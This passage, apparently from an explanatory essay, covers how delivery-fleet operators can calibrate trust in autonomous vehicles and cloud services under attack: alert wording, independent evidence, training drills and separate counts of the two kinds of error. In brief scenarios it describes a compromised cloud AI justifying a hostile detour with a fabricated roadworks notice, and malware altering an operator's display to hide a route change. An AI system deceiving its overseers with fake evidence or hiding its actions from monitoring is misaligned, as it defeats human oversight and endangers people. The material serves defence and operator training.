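Every answer came with an explanation, so the experiment does not show how much trust the explanations added. People may have been unable to check the hard answers. They also rated their trust without having to act on it. Fan and colleagues report that trust fell from 4.1 after one detected attack to nearly 2.0 after ten in a row, but they counted an attack as detected whenever someone gave a rating of 1 to 3. Trust may have fallen partly because people who give ten low ratings in a row tend to give another.

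The result should still worry a delivery company, because a compromised cloud service could explain a detour by citing a fake roadworks notice with a reference number and an estimated delay. An operator who knows the street might notice that there are no roadworks, but one who supervises vehicles in a distant city probably would not.

### What to put in an alert

*Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Kim, Horowitz and colleagues, 2018) describes plans for further experiments with a sentinel for drones. The sentinel's alert would identify the damaged part and might give the number of similar past attacks. The pilot would then see several possible responses, some with predictions of how much of the system would work afterwards and how long recovery would take, along with how far off each prediction might be. The paper gives no results for these experiments, so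 it doesn't show which of these details help.

For the delivery vehicle, an alert might read:

> Vehicle 4's satellite position is 40 metres from its camera position. The cause is unknown. About 1 in 4 alerts like this are attacks. The wheel sensors agree with the cameras. Nobody has checked the cloud map independently. The vehicle is driving slowly by camera and can continue for 2 minutes.

The alert describes the disagreement without calling it an attack, and gives the chance of an attack so the operator does not have to guess. That chance should change with the place and the cargo, as it did for the detector described earlier. She knows from the time limit how long she can investigate. She also needs a short list of responses, including one that is acceptable whether the cause is a fault or an attack.

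Because missed attacks caused the most trouble in the sentinel experiment, the display should also show what the detector cannot check. Otherwise, an operator who sees no alert cannot tell whether the satellite position is sound or the cameras are too dirty to test it.

### Independent evidence

In one of Kim and colleagues' scenarios, malicious software changes a drone's route while a second attack alters the pilot's display to hide the change. A better alert on that display would be useless, so the plan puts the sentinel on a separate computer.

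The delivery operator needs at least one source of evidence that does not pass through the suspect part, such as a tracker that works out the vehicle's position from mobile-phone masts and reports it over a separate connection. To check a claim about roadworks, she should look up the notice on the city's own website, without using a link from the cloud service. Fan and colleagues similarly suggest that software should check each citation or figure in an AI's explanation and mark any it cannot verify, but they did not test this.

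The checks have to be quick enough to finish before the operator must act. If confirming a vehicle's position takes five minutes and the vehicle can safely continue for only two, the operator will have to guess or stop the vehicle. The company should time the checks in a drill with several vehicles raising alerts at once, since an attacker may cause that deliberately.

### Training for rare attacks

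If a fleet suffers two real attacks a year and ten operators share the work, each can expect to handle one about every five years, so operators will not learn much from experience. Kim and colleagues report earlier findings that operators without special preparation could not respond to attacks quickly or choose reliably among the remedies. These operators were unfamiliar with attacks, the recovery technology, and the possibility that an attacker would react to what they did.

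Training should cover detected attacks, missed attacks, false alerts and normal operation. Kim and colleagues' plan has 12 scenarios, three of each kind. An instructor can add the attacker's reaction by changing the attack halfway through a scenario. For example, if the operator switches from satellites to cameras, the instructor can give her a false map.

A course like this could leave operators too suspicious. Half of its scenarios contain an attack, but attacks might cause only 2 percent of anomalies in the company's fleet. An operator who expected the course's rate at work would overestimate the chance of an attack 25-fold. The company should tell operators the real rate and follow the drills with practice on ordinary faults.

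It could also run surprise drills during normal shifts, but operators might then dismiss a real attack as another drill. They should treat every alert as real until someone confirms over a separate link that it was a test. Drills should use simulated vehicles so that a wrong response does not stop a real vehicle in traffic.

### Too much suspicion and too little

Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, measure badly matched trust as the difference between the total reward a team would have earned by following the right opinion each time and what it actually earned. They also built a program that learns from past decisions when to follow each opinion. On data from earlier experiments, the program's choices would have increased rewards by 10 to 38 percent, but they have not tested it with people making live decisions.

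The total cost does not show whether an operator trusts too much or too little. Suppose two operators each handle 1,000 route changes, of which 10 are hostile. Accepting a hostile change costs £500 and refusing a genuine one costs £5.

| Operator | Hostile changes accepted | Genuine changes refused | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 of 10 | 10 of 990 | £2,050 |
| Second | 1 of 10 | 310 of 990 | £2,050 |

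The first operator needs to be more suspicious and the second less so. The company should therefore count the two kinds of mistake separately. It should use test cases with known answers, because in ordinary records an unnoticed attack looks like a correct decision to trust.

Questionnaires may give an earlier warning. *Suspicion, Trust, and Automation* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017) describes one index of how suspicious someone is at a given moment and another of how readily they become suspicious. After drills, the company could use the first index to see whether operators' suspicion rose when an attack began and fell once independent evidence had ruled it out. An operator who remains suspicious despite that evidence may need a clearer rule about when to stop checking.

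If several operators suddenly start refusing genuine requests, an attacker may be making a sound component look broken. The company should investigate the component and its alerts before retraining the operators.
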